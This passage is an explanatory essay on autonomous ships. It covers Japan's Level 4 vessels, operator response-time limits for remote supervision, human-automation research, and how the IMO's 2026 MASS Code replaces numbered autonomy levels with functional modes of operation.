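The ten-level scale does not record how far ahead a person consents, or to how much. MUNIN's voyage plan raised the same difficulty, but B0|BZERO adds to it because the master and selected officers can adjust many of the limits. Adjustable limits make sense, since a roll that is alarming on one ship is routine on another. But two ships with identical software could then be autonomous in quite different weather, and the weather in which a ship could be autonomous might change when a new master joined, so a surveyor would want to see the settings as well as the software. *Learning to Swim* acknowledges that so much freedom leaves room for human error.

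A later paper from the project, *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge* (2023), describes the eight hours as navigation within a "predefined operational envelope" and requires the arrangement to be as safe as conventional technology. If the master can adjust the envelope, a safety assessment has to cover the widest settings the master may choose.

### Level 4 with a crew on board

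Japan's MEGURI2040 programme has gone furthest in putting such systems into ordinary service. By the end of March 2026, four ships had passed the Japanese government's inspection as autonomous vessels:

| Ship | Service | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Ferry for 500 passengers between Shin-Okayama and the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | New container ship on a route between Kobe and Tokyo | January 2026 |
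| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Roll-on/roll-off cargo ship between Kushiro and Hitachi | February or March 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship between Kobe and Nagoya | March 2026 |

The third date is uncertain. A notice from the shipping company "K" Line, reposted by Sea and Job, gives 9 February, but the programme's sponsor says the inspection was in March, perhaps because it announced the result then.

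That sponsor, the Nippon Foundation, assigns all four ships to "Level 4". The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) explains in a footnote that this level comes from the scale for cars and is used "for convenience" while the IMO discusses definitions for ships. It means fully autonomous navigation in a designated area, under certain conditions, without human intervention. Lloyd's Register's AL4 and the IMO's degree four are defined differently, so "Level 4" in a headline could have at least three meanings.

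Olympia Dream Seto's first winter shows that a ship's label can differ greatly from its daily practice. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025) describes a two-step certification. After a design inspection in July 2025, the ferry counted as an "initial MASS", which needs human intervention in every task of its automated navigation system. In December, a second inspection checked that the sensors and route-planning software worked in the crowded Seto Inland Sea, and the ferry was then allowed to operate as a full MASS. The foundation announced the start of commercial navigation with functions equivalent to Level 4.

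The operator was more cautious and would make full use of the functions once the crew knew the system better, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. In *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*, the Nippon Foundation expected Level 4 navigation to begin by the end of March 2026, and the foundation later reported that it had. So for some time that winter, passengers travelled on a ferry that had Level 4 equipment and permission to use it, while the crew were still learning the system. The ferry's equipment, permit and daily operation could each have been at a different level at the same time.

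The system observes the surroundings, adjusts the course and controls the steering and propulsion. In a demonstration, the ferry detected a ship ahead and changed its route. Experienced seafarers stay on board and can override the system in an emergency.

The Level 4 claim can be true with a crew aboard, as long as the system doesn't need them. On the Rhine scheme, also modelled on the levels for cars, only a vessel at level 4 or above can do without people when something fails. If *Olympia Dream Seto* could reach a safe state without any help from its crew, level 4 is correct and the crew are an extra safeguard. If somebody has to use the override when the system fails, level 3 would be nearer. A trip completed "without human intervention" doesn't show which level applies, because a ferry at either level could do that when nothing goes wrong.

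*Genbu* has received several labels in a few months. The Nippon Foundation (2026) calls it equivalent to Level 4, within boundaries such as specific routes or mapped coastal corridors. The transport ministry approved it as an autonomous vessel. ClassNK has given it the notation AUTO-Nav2(All), for ships with an autonomous navigation system that ClassNK has approved, as Marine Link (2026) reported in April. These labels serve different readers and don't contradict each other, but a port couldn't learn from any of them how many seafarers are on board.

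The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (June 2026) describes *Genbu* and the roll-on/roll-off ship as operating fully autonomously on regular routes. Three months earlier, the ministry's most senior official had said that the ministry would use data from the four ships to prepare for "full-fledged commercial navigation by around 2030". The two statements are compatible if the current voyages are a supervised first stage. Two centres ashore can also support several of the ships at once by monitoring engines and planning routes. The foundation presents the technology mainly as a way to reduce crews' workload, and the president of the seamen's union hoped it would help attract the next generation of crew members, although "fully autonomous" on its own would suggest that the ships need no crew.

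### "Not applicable"

Ships like these are still rare. In guidance for the insurer West, published on 6 May 2026, Crossley advises answering "Not applicable" for most conventionally operated ships when a form asks for a degree of autonomy.

The wording of the first degree suggests a different answer. It covers ships with automated processes and decision support, where some operations may run unsupervised at times while seafarers on board are ready to take control. A cargo ship with an empty engine room at night and a duty engineer on call fits that description, as does almost any ship with an autopilot and a radar plotter. Reading the definition carefully may therefore make an owner more likely to get the answer wrong.

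The IMO's list also has no category 0 for ordinary operation by people, unlike those of SARUMS, Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas and the Rhine commission. The IMO had less need of one, because it was asking how its treaties would apply to a new kind of ship. But an owner filling in a form for an ordinary ship will naturally choose degree one, because it is the lowest number available.

Crossley's test is whether the automation reduces, replaces or relocates people's control of the ship. An owner should declare a degree only if the ship has a clearly defined arrangement for remote control, intervention from shore, or autonomous decisions beyond those of normal equipment. Such a ship normally has supporting documents, including approvals from its flag state and classification society and an account of how people oversee it. The owner of a conventional ship declared at degree one could not produce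 these documents if an insurer asked for them.

He wrote before the MASS Code was adopted, but its preamble supports his advice, since it also excludes ships that merely have enhanced automation. The advice works well for ships at either end of the range of autonomy. *Zhi Fei*, *Yara Birkeland* and the four Japanese ships should declare something. The *MOL Glide*, which had B0|BZERO's sensors on board but officers keeping every watch as usual, could presumably have answered "Not applicable".

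*Alder* is closer to the boundary between "Not applicable" and a degree of autonomy. Its software proposes a turn and waits for the officer, so people on board still control the ship, and "Not applicable" seems right. If the owner changed one setting so that the software turned the ship unless the officer objected, it would go beyond what normal bridge equipment does, and the owner would have to pick a degree. Degree one could fit because seafarers are on board and ready to take control, but degree four could also fit because the ship's system makes the decision. Crossley recommends asking for clarification early, which for *Alder* would mean before anyone changes the setting.

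## Can a supervisor do what the middle levels assume?

Whether *Alder*'s owner chooses approval or veto, the officer has to understand the crossing before time runs out. A level defines what the officer may do, but speeds, distances and people determine whether there is time to do it. A designer can calculate some of this in advance. The rest depends on how people behave after hours of supervising a system that rarely needs them, and the evidence on that is limited for ships.

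### Ten minutes to respond

Suppose the cargo ship in the crossing has nobody on board, and its system takes 2.5 minutes to establish the risk of collision and choose a turn. The system then alerts an operator ashore. The two vessels are now 7 miles apart, and 10 of the 12.5 minutes between detection and the 3-mile mark remain.

Rødseth and colleagues, whose matrix rests on the same comparison, use two quantities to judge whether such an alert comes early enough. The *maximum response time*, $T_{MR}$, is the longest the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The *response deadline*, $T_{DL}$, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. Both apply to one particular operational scenario, and safe operation requires

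$$T_{DL} > T_{MR}.$$

In the crossing, $T_{DL}$ is 10 minutes, and $T_{MR}$ depends on what the operator is doing when the alert arrives. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, thinks that seconds could be enough for an officer who has been following the situation from the bridge, but that an operator who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes. The table uses Rødseth and colleagues' rough values of one minute for an operator who is awake and 20 for one who is asleep. The value for the busy operator is an assumed six minutes, five to leave the other ship in a safe state and one for this ship.

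| Operator | Longest response time | Margin before the 3-mile mark | Latest distance for the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the desk | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 3.4 miles |
| Busy with another ship | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 5.4 miles |
| On call and asleep | 20 minutes | 10 minutes too late | 11 miles |

The last column is the 3 miles plus the distance by which the gap shrinks while the operator responds:

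$$3 + 24 \times \frac{T_{MR}}{60}.$$

The system would have to give the alert at 11 miles to leave enough time for the sleeping operator. Since it needs 2.5 minutes to reach a decision, its sensors would have to detect the other ship at 12 miles instead of 8. Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather, with a good long-range radar. No radar would help in a strait, where another ship may appear from behind a headland at 4 miles.

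The one-minute figure is optimistic. In the earlier versions of the crossing, the officer took three minutes to check the other ship's bearing. An operator can read a proposal and press a button within a minute, but probably can't find out whether the proposal is right in that time. With the bearing check included, the busy operator needs nine minutes and has one left.

If the operator responds late, a ship that needs approval to turn is still heading for the other vessel, while a ship that turns unless vetoed has made a turn that nobody checked. The operator has to veto the turn before the countdown ends, which is before the 3-mile mark. With a two-minute countdown, the operator at the desk can object in time, but the busy operator doesn't respond until four minutes after the ship starts turning. A seven-minute countdown would give the busy operator time to object and leave three minutes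 for another plan.

The condition compares a longest time with a shortest one, so averages can't show whether it is met. An operator who usually responds in two minutes but takes 12 on one call in 50 doesn't meet a 10-minute deadline, and a trial would need many calls to reveal this. Rødseth and Wennersberg base their estimate of under a minute on car experiments in which seven seconds may have been enough, but they point out that gaining awareness of a ship's situation is a different process.

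### When the automation stops

An operator can also be at the right station in time and still perform badly. Someone who has only been watching a system may notice a fault late, misunderstand it, or have forgotten how to do the job by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested whether sharing the work in different ways reduces the problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) apparently reports the same experiment at greater length. The participants were 30 university students, not mariners, who played a computer game that resembled a crude radar screen. Boxes of various colours and sizes moved towards the centre at different speeds. Players earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost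 points for any that reached the centre. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

Each student played for four ten-minute periods. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random intervals and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times and asked questions to test whether the student had noticed what was on the screen, understood it and could predict what would happen next.

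The experiment used a different set of ten levels from the 1978 scale. Each level assigned four functions (monitoring, producing options, selecting one and carrying it out) to the human, the computer or both. The table shows six of the levels. It omits monitoring, which the human did alone at level 1 and shared with the computer at the other five shown.

| Level in the experiment | Produces options | Selects | Carries out | Result |
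|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, manual control | Human | Human | Human | Most boxes missed |
| 2, action support | Human | Human | Both | Many boxes tackled |
| 3, batch processing | Human | Human | Computer | Many boxes tackled, poor recovery from failures |
| 7, rigid system | Computer | Human | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed |
| 8, automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the fewest missed, good understanding, poor recovery |
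| 9, supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Good understanding |

The results did not steadily improve or worsen with the level of automation. Players gained most from automation that carried out their choices, but only while it worked. After a failure, those who had been lining up boxes for the computer to process (levels 3 and 8) took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley think this was because these players were concentrating on future boxes when they had to take over the current ones. An operator ashore who is revising tomorrow's route for one ship when another needs help would be in much the same position.

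Students had a lower workload when the computer made or shared the selection. They also understood the state of the game better, presumably because they had more time to look at the screen. So handing over a decision doesn't always make a person less aware, at least in a game that keeps both hands busy. An operator watching an empty ocean already has plenty of time to look, so handing over decisions might not improve their awareness.

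Performance was significantly worse when student and computer produced options together than when either did so alone. A decision-support system on the bridge that lists turns and invites the officer to add others might slow the decision in the same way, although the officer has minutes to make one choice, while the students had to choose continuously.

The experiment has limits as evidence about ships. Thirty people is a small sample for comparing ten levels. In a trial with failures, a student spent three of the ten minutes in manual control and would soon have learned to expect it, whereas a ship's system may run for weeks without a fault. Students also could not miss the failures, because the game switched them to manual control. Finally, none of the ten levels isolates the difference between approval and veto, because they specify how the work is divided but not what happens if the human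 says nothing.

### From eighteen experiments to a control room

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments. They ranked the systems by Wickens's overall measure, which merges stages and levels, and compared routine performance, performance when the automation failed, workload and situation awareness.

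According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but worsened awareness and recovery from failure. The harm was clearest once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In the crossing, a plotter that calculates how close two ships will pass is on the safer side because it only analyses information. Software that picks a 40-degree turn is selecting an action, even if it then waits for approval.

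The middle levels keep a human involved for when the software is wrong. If the combined result holds at sea, automating the decision makes the human less useful at those times. But that result conflicts with the students' better understanding under automated selection, so the effect on awareness probably varies with the task. A designer shouldn't rely on a meta-analysis to predict the effect on a particular bridge.

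Jamieson and Skraaning, the sceptics about levels, looked for this trade-off in realistic nuclear control-room work and didn't find it. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues selected their studies by reasonable criteria, but object that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in size, and behave in ways that nobody can derive from the parts. They would rather observe real work settings and draw design principles from what they learn there.

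It is hard to judge how much weight to give the missing trade-off. Nuclear operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues in the room, which might protect them from losing track. But studies of professionals in realistic simulators tend to be small and noisy, so they can miss a real effect. A remote operations centre is somewhere between the laboratory and the control room. Its operators would be professionals with colleagues nearby, as in a nuclear plant, but one operator might switch between several ships in an hour. Neither the laboratory research nor the nuclear research settles what would happen there, and a flag state would be taking a risk if it relied on the nuclear result alone.

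### MUNIN's operators and their six ships

MacKinnon and colleagues describe three rounds of simulator tests of MUNIN's shore control centre, in which each operator had six ships. The first two rounds, in September 2014 and February 2015, took place at a simulation centre in Warnemünde, Germany, and presented one event on one ship at a time. The third, in May 2015 at Chalmers University in Sweden, presented several alarms at once.

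The participants had real navigational experience, which makes these tests more relevant to ships than a game with students. MacKinnon and colleagues don't say how many took part. Six nautical officers helped to design the operator's displays in a separate exercise. The evidence came mostly from scenarios, questionnaires and interviews afterwards.

| What the project tested | Result |
|---|---|
| An operator can set a ship on autonomous operation as the boarding team leaves | Not declined |
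| An operator has time to get into the loop for sudden direct control, with another vessel at, for instance, 4 miles | Not declined |
| An operator can deal with an engine fault and change the voyage plan | Not declined |
| An operator can look after six ships when two events happen at once | Inconclusive, provisionally not declined |
| A team ashore can steer safely and exactly with the support system | Declined |

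"Not declined" means that the tests gave no reason to reject the claim, which is much weaker than proof. The second row is the most relevant to the crossing. An operator called at 4 miles would have 2.5 minutes before the 3-mile mark, the same as *Birch*'s officer. But the result doesn't include a measured response time, so it can't provide a value for $T_{MR}$ in Rødseth's condition.

The Chalmers tests were more like a difficult day at work. In six scenarios, one or two of the ships triggered yellow flags, red flags or both, for problems such as an unidentified object, a departure from the planned track or a false alarm, while radio calls and other office business interrupted the operator. The participants generally coped by deciding which problem to deal with first. In the questionnaire, they gave their highest ratings to the concentration the work required. MacKinnon and colleagues concluded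 that the design allowed safe monitoring of six ships, but warned that more complex events might still overload an operator. Some of the software was unfinished at the time.

Even in the hardest scenarios, at least four of the six ships stayed quiet. The scenarios also didn't reproduce an uneventful shift. MacKinnon and colleagues expected the operator to do nothing but monitor on a normal day, but someone who comes to a simulator for a test knows that something is about to happen. A better test of the middle levels would call on an operator to step in during the seventh hour of an uneventful night shift, some months into the job.

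The remote steering tests failed for more practical reasons. The operators weren't properly familiar with how the ship handled, the support system's functions were limited, and the simulation responded with a delay of about two seconds. Rødseth's condition includes being ready to act, so an operator who understands everything within a minute but can't steer the ship properly hasn't really met it. Porathe doubts that operators who lost their ship-handling skills long ago could manage fully manual control. He suggests letting them set a heading and speed or drag a point on the planned route, and leaving the rest to the ship. This would be enough in the crossing, where the operator only needs the ship to make a different turn.

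An operator ashore may lack practice, and also can't work the ship's equipment by hand. On a crewed ship, people are the backup when advanced systems fail, and they can use simpler equipment, down to handwheels on valves, according to Lützhöft and Earthy's *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024).

### How many ships per operator?

Rødseth and Wennersberg still used MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator as the maximum in 2023, with other staff to take over incidents that the operator can't quickly resolve. The figure was meant for the open ocean with little traffic. Porathe expects fewer ships per operator in complex waters and probably only one during mooring.

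The response condition gives a way to test any such number. Suppose that several ships call at the same moment, that each call occupies the operator for five minutes, and that the operator needs one minute to get into a new situation. The ship that comes $k$th in the queue waits

$$T_{MR} = 1 + 5(k - 1)\ \text{minutes}.$$

The second ship gets an answer after six minutes and the third after 11, so with a 10-minute deadline the operator can handle two simultaneous calls but not three. That limit is the same for three ships or 30, but the number of ships affects how often three calls coincide.

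Calls often won't be independent, because fog can cover a whole stretch of coast, and a satellite fault or a bad software update can affect every ship on the desk within the same minute. Three calls at once might be very rare if calls were independent, but these shared causes make them more likely. A sensible operator would deal with the most urgent call first, as MUNIN's participants did. A supervisor could pass calls to somebody else, but only if somebody else is free, and after a satellite fault the other operators have the same problem.

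Experience with real ships is at an early stage. Massterly, which runs the remote operations centre for *Yara Birkeland* and Asko's two ships, has supervised all three at once for the first time, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The trial is part of a project that Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping company Wilhelmsen launched in November 2024. It doesn't establish how many ships one operator can safely handle.

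Giving each operator fewer ships isn't always better, however. Rødseth and Wennersberg advise against having one person continuously watch one ship on which almost nothing happens, because people lose track of a situation that never requires them to act. They would free the operator to do other work and rely on the system to call. Porathe suggests scheduling each operator for periods at different *operator readiness levels*, each with its own number of ships and longest response time, so that a quiet ocean watch might follow a port entrance. The ships would receive the current level and adapt to it. In the crossing, the system would have to call by 5.4 miles if the operator might need six minutes to respond, but it could wait longer if the operator was at the desk, which would avoid some unnecessary calls.

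### Getting into the loop faster

The other way to meet the deadline is for the supervisor to respond faster. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, treat this as a design requirement, saying that the interface must give the human enough time to understand the situation and do the right thing.

The near-grounding of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* in 2019 shows what can happen when a warning is poor. On 23 March the ship was sailing along the Norwegian coast in worsening weather with 1,373 passengers and crew. Between 05:00 and 09:00 its diesel generators, which also powered the propulsion, raised 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each alarm, and all of them cleared within seconds. The first low-pressure alarm of the afternoon sounded at 13:37. Eight minutes later two generators shut down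 automatically to prevent damage, and by 13:58 the ship had no propulsion in winds of about 50 knots. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored power.

Porathe pieced this account together before investigators published their final report. He argues that the system should have let the crew postpone the shutdown, which would have risked the engines but might have got the ship to sheltered water half an hour away. The engineers were awake and on board, so eight minutes might well have been enough to decide. But they presumably didn't realise that the alarms could lead to a sudden stop, and they had no way of knowing they had a deadline.

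Porathe's design for a remote operations centre addresses this. When a ship alerts the operator, a large screen shows only what the operator needs to catch up. In the crossing, it might show the other vessel as it would look from the bridge, the weather, the rule that applies and the turn the system plans to make. A shrinking pie chart counts down the time until the ship acts by itself. Before then, the operator can veto the turn by clicking on another manoeuvre or, as a last resort, taking manual control. Porathe presents the design as a concept and reports no experiment on how many seconds it saves.

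It also has a weakness that he acknowledges, because the screen can explain a situation only if the system has interpreted it correctly. On *Birch*, where the sensors missed a wooden fishing boat, the screen would correctly cite the rule for the crossing, show clear water to starboard and recommend turning into it. A good explanation might make the operator accept that turn sooner. A live camera picture next to the system's chart would help more, since the operator might then see the boat.

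Research on explanations for autonomous ships has grown quickly since 2020. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025 and found that unsafe human actions occur mostly during handovers and emergencies, when explanations have to be short. They also report that a mismatch between the operator's beliefs and the system's model of the situation adds to mental stress and impairs decisions. They propose an adaptive display that estimates the operator's state, for instance from workload measurements, and adjusts what it explains and when.

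That is reasonable, because a full explanation that helps a rested operator with nine minutes to spare could take up all the time a busy operator has. But the adaptive display is a proposed framework, and the review doesn't establish how much faster or safer it would make a takeover. Before a regulator accepted a shorter response time because of a better display, the designer would have to measure response times with trained operators, including when the system's explanation was wrong.

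### What "on the loop" leaves open

Whether an operator "on the loop" can override a high-impact decision, as Lloyd's Register's AL4 requires, depends on the response times in the table. The cargo ship is designed to operate at level 6, with a two-minute countdown before it turns. If the operator is busy for six minutes, the ship is effectively at level 7, because the operator learns of the turn after it has begun. The ship may return to level 6 ten minutes later, when the operator's other call is over.

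Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of remote supervisor. A backup operator assesses incoming navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator stands by until the system requests help. Many people would call both "on the loop". If the sensors miss the fishing boat, a backup operator might still spot it on a camera, but a passive operator gets no alert, so there is no deadline to compare with a response time. The condition $T_{DL} > T_{MR}$ protects a ship only from problems that its automation can recognise in advance.

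An owner who wants "human on the loop" to be a meaningful requirement therefore has to specify how quickly the operator must respond, how much warning the ship must give, and how many calls may arrive at once. Surveyors could then test the claim by triggering a call from the ship without notice at four in the morning, while the operator is dealing with another vessel.

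## Why does the international code of 2026 use no numbered levels?

An owner can't describe response times, warnings and simultaneous calls with a single level of autonomy. Under the IMO's MASS Code, the owner instead describes how people and software run each function, and the flag state assesses the description. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" instead of "must".

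The Code contains no level or degree of autonomy in any of its 24 chapters, certificate forms or annexes. It comes closest when it defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", but it provides no way to measure that degree. Any report that the Code sorts ships into four degrees is therefore wrong. Those degrees come from the IMO's earlier review of its treaties. The IMO's own announcement is a little imprecise because it describes when "a ship is considered autonomous", whereas the Code's definition of "autonomous" covers processes and equipment, not ships.

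### Provisions for functions, not ships

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) gives no reason in its account of the debate for leaving out the degrees, but the Code's structure suggests one. The Code addresses matters "at the functional level", and its provisions apply to individual autonomous or remotely operated functions even if people on board handle the rest. Navigation alone has four sub-functions: voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring.

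A cargo ship with a full crew might use software to avoid other vessels while its officers plan every voyage. Of the provisions on these two tasks, only those on collision avoidance would apply to the ship. Knowing whether it was at degree one or degree four would not help anyone work out which provisions apply.

The certificate follows the same pattern. It has nine boxes, one for each chapter from navigation to machinery. A tick means that the ship complied with that chapter where the flag state considers other IMO rules impracticable or insufficient. Counting the ticks would not produce a level of autonomy, because a ship that chooses all its own turns might have fewer ticks than one for which a person ashore makes every decision.

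The Code still needs a lower limit, and the flag state has to set it case by case. Enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. *Birch*, whose system filters the radar picture and proposes a turn for the officer to accept, could be hard to classify. One flag state might regard the system as advanced decision support, and another might decide that software had replaced the lookout. A numbered threshold would give them a common limit to apply, even if they still disagreed about which side of it *Birch* fell on.

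### How the four stages got into the definitions

The Code has no scale, but its definition of a control action keeps the four stages that Parasuraman and his co-authors used in 2000: "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions".

The stages were already in the draft that IACS, the association of classification societies, reviewed in February 2024. The draft named a source for many of its definitions but not for the one that lists the stages, so it isn't clear who introduced them. IACS wanted to replace "or" with "and" because it regarded a control action as made up of all four stages, but the IMO kept "or".

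The draft Code credited its definition of "autonomous" to RBAT, a method for assessing the risks of autonomous ships, but IACS pointed out that it came from ISO's 2022 vocabulary. The final Code keeps ISO's requirement for design and verification, but the equipment now has to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" instead of running without human assistance.

IACS had proposed a stricter test, which required an autonomous system to perform all four stages independently of human control. *Birch*'s avoidance system would fail that test because an officer makes the decision. Under the Code, its acquisition and analysis could be autonomous even though its decision was not. This describes *Birch* better, but it also allows more systems to count as autonomous. Read literally, the definition could cover an ordinary radar plotter that somebody had verified to work unaided. Only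 the exclusion of enhanced automation keeps a ship with such a plotter from counting as a MASS.

The draft also contained a Danish proposal in which autonomous functions "perceive, learn, reason" and, in one bracketed version, act with self-awareness. None of that is in the final definitions.

### What a mode of operation has to state

In place of a level, the Code has modes of operation. The IMO committee agreed on this term in June 2023, according to IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*. A mode is the condition under which a ship's functions run: autonomously or remotely, with or without people on board. Its description should identify:

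- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
- which agents, human or software, perform them;
- how the functions are supervised, and by which agents;
- where each agent is, on board or elsewhere;
- which other systems and people take part in the control action.

The Record of MASS, a form attached to the ship's certificate, has a table for this. The table has a block for each phase of the voyage, and each function in a block has a row with space for three modes. For the crossing, in a phase called "open sea", the row might look like this, with illustrative entries.

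| Function | Mode of operation | Function allocation and location | Supervision and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision and grounding avoidance | 1: autonomous, nobody on board | Avoidance software, on the ship | Remote operator, at the remote operations centre |
| | 2: remotely operated, nobody on board | Remote operator, at the centre | Master, at the centre |
| | 3: autonomous, crew on board | Avoidance software, on the ship | Officer of the watch, on the bridge |

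Degree four could cover both mode 1 and mode 3, but the record separates them, so a port official could see from it whether to expect anyone on board.

But the entry for mode 1 reads the same whether the operator may veto the turn, always receives a report afterwards, or has to ask for one (levels 6, 7 and 8 on the ten-level scale). The Code calls for a description of *how* agents supervise a function, so the owner could add "operator has two minutes to object", but the form's column heading, "Supervision & Location", doesn't prompt owners to do so. A flag state that cares what happens when the operator doesn't respond should insist on that detail.

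Approval (level 5) is harder to classify under the code. If the software proposes a turn and waits for the operator, it doesn't determine the decision without human intervention, but the operator doesn't do the whole job remotely either. The owner would have to divide the function, making the software responsible for acquisition and analysis and the operator responsible for the decision. The definition of control action allows this division because it uses the word "or".

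Such detail belongs in the task allocation summary, a separate document that accompanies the record. It describes how people and systems share tasks in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, with "particular focus" on control actions, meaning the four stages. It should also let the flag state evaluate the operators' expected workload. The summary would finally record officially that people keep the lookout on *Alder* and the system keeps it on *Birch*.

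The Code also addresses what happens when one operator is given more ships to watch, a change that altered none of the labels in the earlier comparison of schemes. If a flag state has approved a remote operations centre for one ship and the company adds a second, the Code suggests that the assumptions behind the approval may need review. A centre that operates several ships also needs a watch plan approved by every flag state involved.

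### Limits that the ship can check

Under the Code, a mode applies only within certain limits. The *operational design domain* is the range of conditions in which one system can work as intended, and the *operational envelope* sets the limits for the whole ship.

Suppose the cameras on the uncrewed cargo ship ice over, putting the avoidance system outside its design domain. If the radar is good enough for the ship to continue safely at a lower speed, and the envelope allows for this, the ship is in a "degraded state" but still within its envelope. If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves the envelope and should enter a fallback state. If the fallback state can't contain the problem, a contingency plan takes effect.

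A passage in the chapter on system design confuses this sequence. It describes systems that recover from a failure and continue at reduced performance, and adds "fallback state" in brackets, although elsewhere this would usually be a degraded state. An owner who followed that passage would record a fallback whenever an iced-over camera reduced the system's performance.

Each autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. This is very close to Rødseth's constrained autonomy and would exclude his partial autonomy. The Code gives "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" as one example of a limit, but the owner has to supply and justify X.

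### Where the old scale survives

Although the Code has no levels, several of its provisions restrict where a function can be on the ten-level scale.

| Matter | What the Code provides | Ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage plan | The system cannot use or change the plan without the master's approval | 5 at most |
| Avoiding another ship | Action must be timely and follow the collision regulations | No fixed level |
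| Entering a fallback state | The ship can notify crew and remote operators | 7 |
| Navigation in general | A person can override the system immediately | Rules out a level 10 system that ignores orders |

The first row has an odd gap. The Code explicitly bans using an unapproved plan in its provisions for a system that is given a plan, but for a system that develops its own, it only calls for the plan to be in a form that "allows the master to approve" it. The drafters presumably meant the ban to cover both, since a plan written by software seems to need checking at least as much.

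Approval of the voyage plan may also affect the crossing. The navigation system should keep the ship within predefined limits of deviation from the route and alert the master if the ship must depart from the plan. If the limit were less than 2.3 nautical miles, the 40-degree turn would require an alert.

The Code does not make clear whether such a departure also counts as a change to the plan, which would need the master's approval. If it does, the turn would drop to level 5, and the ship could keep heading for the other vessel if the master was too busy to approve the turn in time. An owner can avoid this problem by setting the limit wide enough for an ordinary give-way turn wherever there is room.

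The means of override should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and available wherever people can control the ship's navigation. It should also let them take control "immediately". On a bridge, the override could be a switch. An operator ashore has to send the command over a data link, so "immediately" can only mean as soon as the link allows.

The Code also makes a human master responsible for the ship in every mode. The master may be ashore, and several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. If there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too. Read literally, this would require a master on board whenever a technician sailed on a ship that is normally steered from ashore. The Code sets no numerical limit on how many ships a single master ashore may be responsible for.

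The flag state may waive some of these restrictions, depending on the ship's functions and intended operations. The chapters it may waive are in the part of the Code that covers voyage plans and override. The master's responsibility is in a different part, whose principles apply to every MASS.

### Does required oversight contradict autonomy?

One of the Code's objectives is to require "human oversight and control", yet autonomous equipment by definition works "without human intervention". If someone must always supervise the equipment, it seems fair to ask in what sense it is autonomous.

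The definition concerns who determines a control action, and the oversight provisions concern who can step in, so the two don't conflict. In the crossing, if the operator ashore says nothing while the software chooses a turn and the ship makes it, the software has determined the action without human intervention, although the operator could have stopped it. The definition also applies only "under specified conditions", so the same equipment can be autonomous on the open sea and need a person in a crowded strait.

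The stronger version of the objection concerns paragraph 8.7.2, which states that operating a MASS without any human interaction "has limitations", and that the responsible crew and remote operators should therefore "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. Read strictly, this would rule out relying on an officer asleep in a cabin or an operator who needs six minutes to finish with another ship. Autonomy would then save little, because each ship would need someone ready at all times.

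A less strict reading is more plausible. Two paragraphs later, the Code calls for people to have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume responsibility. Someone always ready at once would not need ample time. "Prepared" can therefore mean prepared before the ship needs help, as Rødseth and colleagues' response-time condition requires. However, the Code does not set this time in minutes, so two flag states could approve quite different arrangements.

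The word "always" is still a problem when the link fails. Under the Code, a ship that loses its connection should enter a fallback state if necessary. So should a ship whose remote operations centre has been compromised, unless another control location can take over. If the ship has nobody on board, no one can then supervise it, override it or take over. Its predefined response should still avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. If the ship is crossing another vessel's path at the time, it could have to keep clear without any human help.

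The contradiction is between a duty to be able to take over at all times and provisions for times when nobody can, not in the definition of "autonomous". The IMO could remove it in the mandatory code by limiting the duty to ships within their operational envelope. Until then, a flag state has to treat the fallback as an exception, which is probably what the drafters intended.

IACS proposed defining a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human "control" instead of human "interaction", to reflect the crew's active involvement. That definition would have been much harder to defend, because the Code requires human control of these ships.

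### What degrees could still do

The case against degree labels is strong for a certificate. A ship may run several modes on one voyage, and a surveyor has to test each function against its own limits. The cost is paperwork. If a ship had ten functions, five voyage phases and two modes for each function, the table would have

$$10 \times 5 \times 2 = 100$$

entries. An owner could merge many of them, but nobody would read the result as quickly as "degree three".

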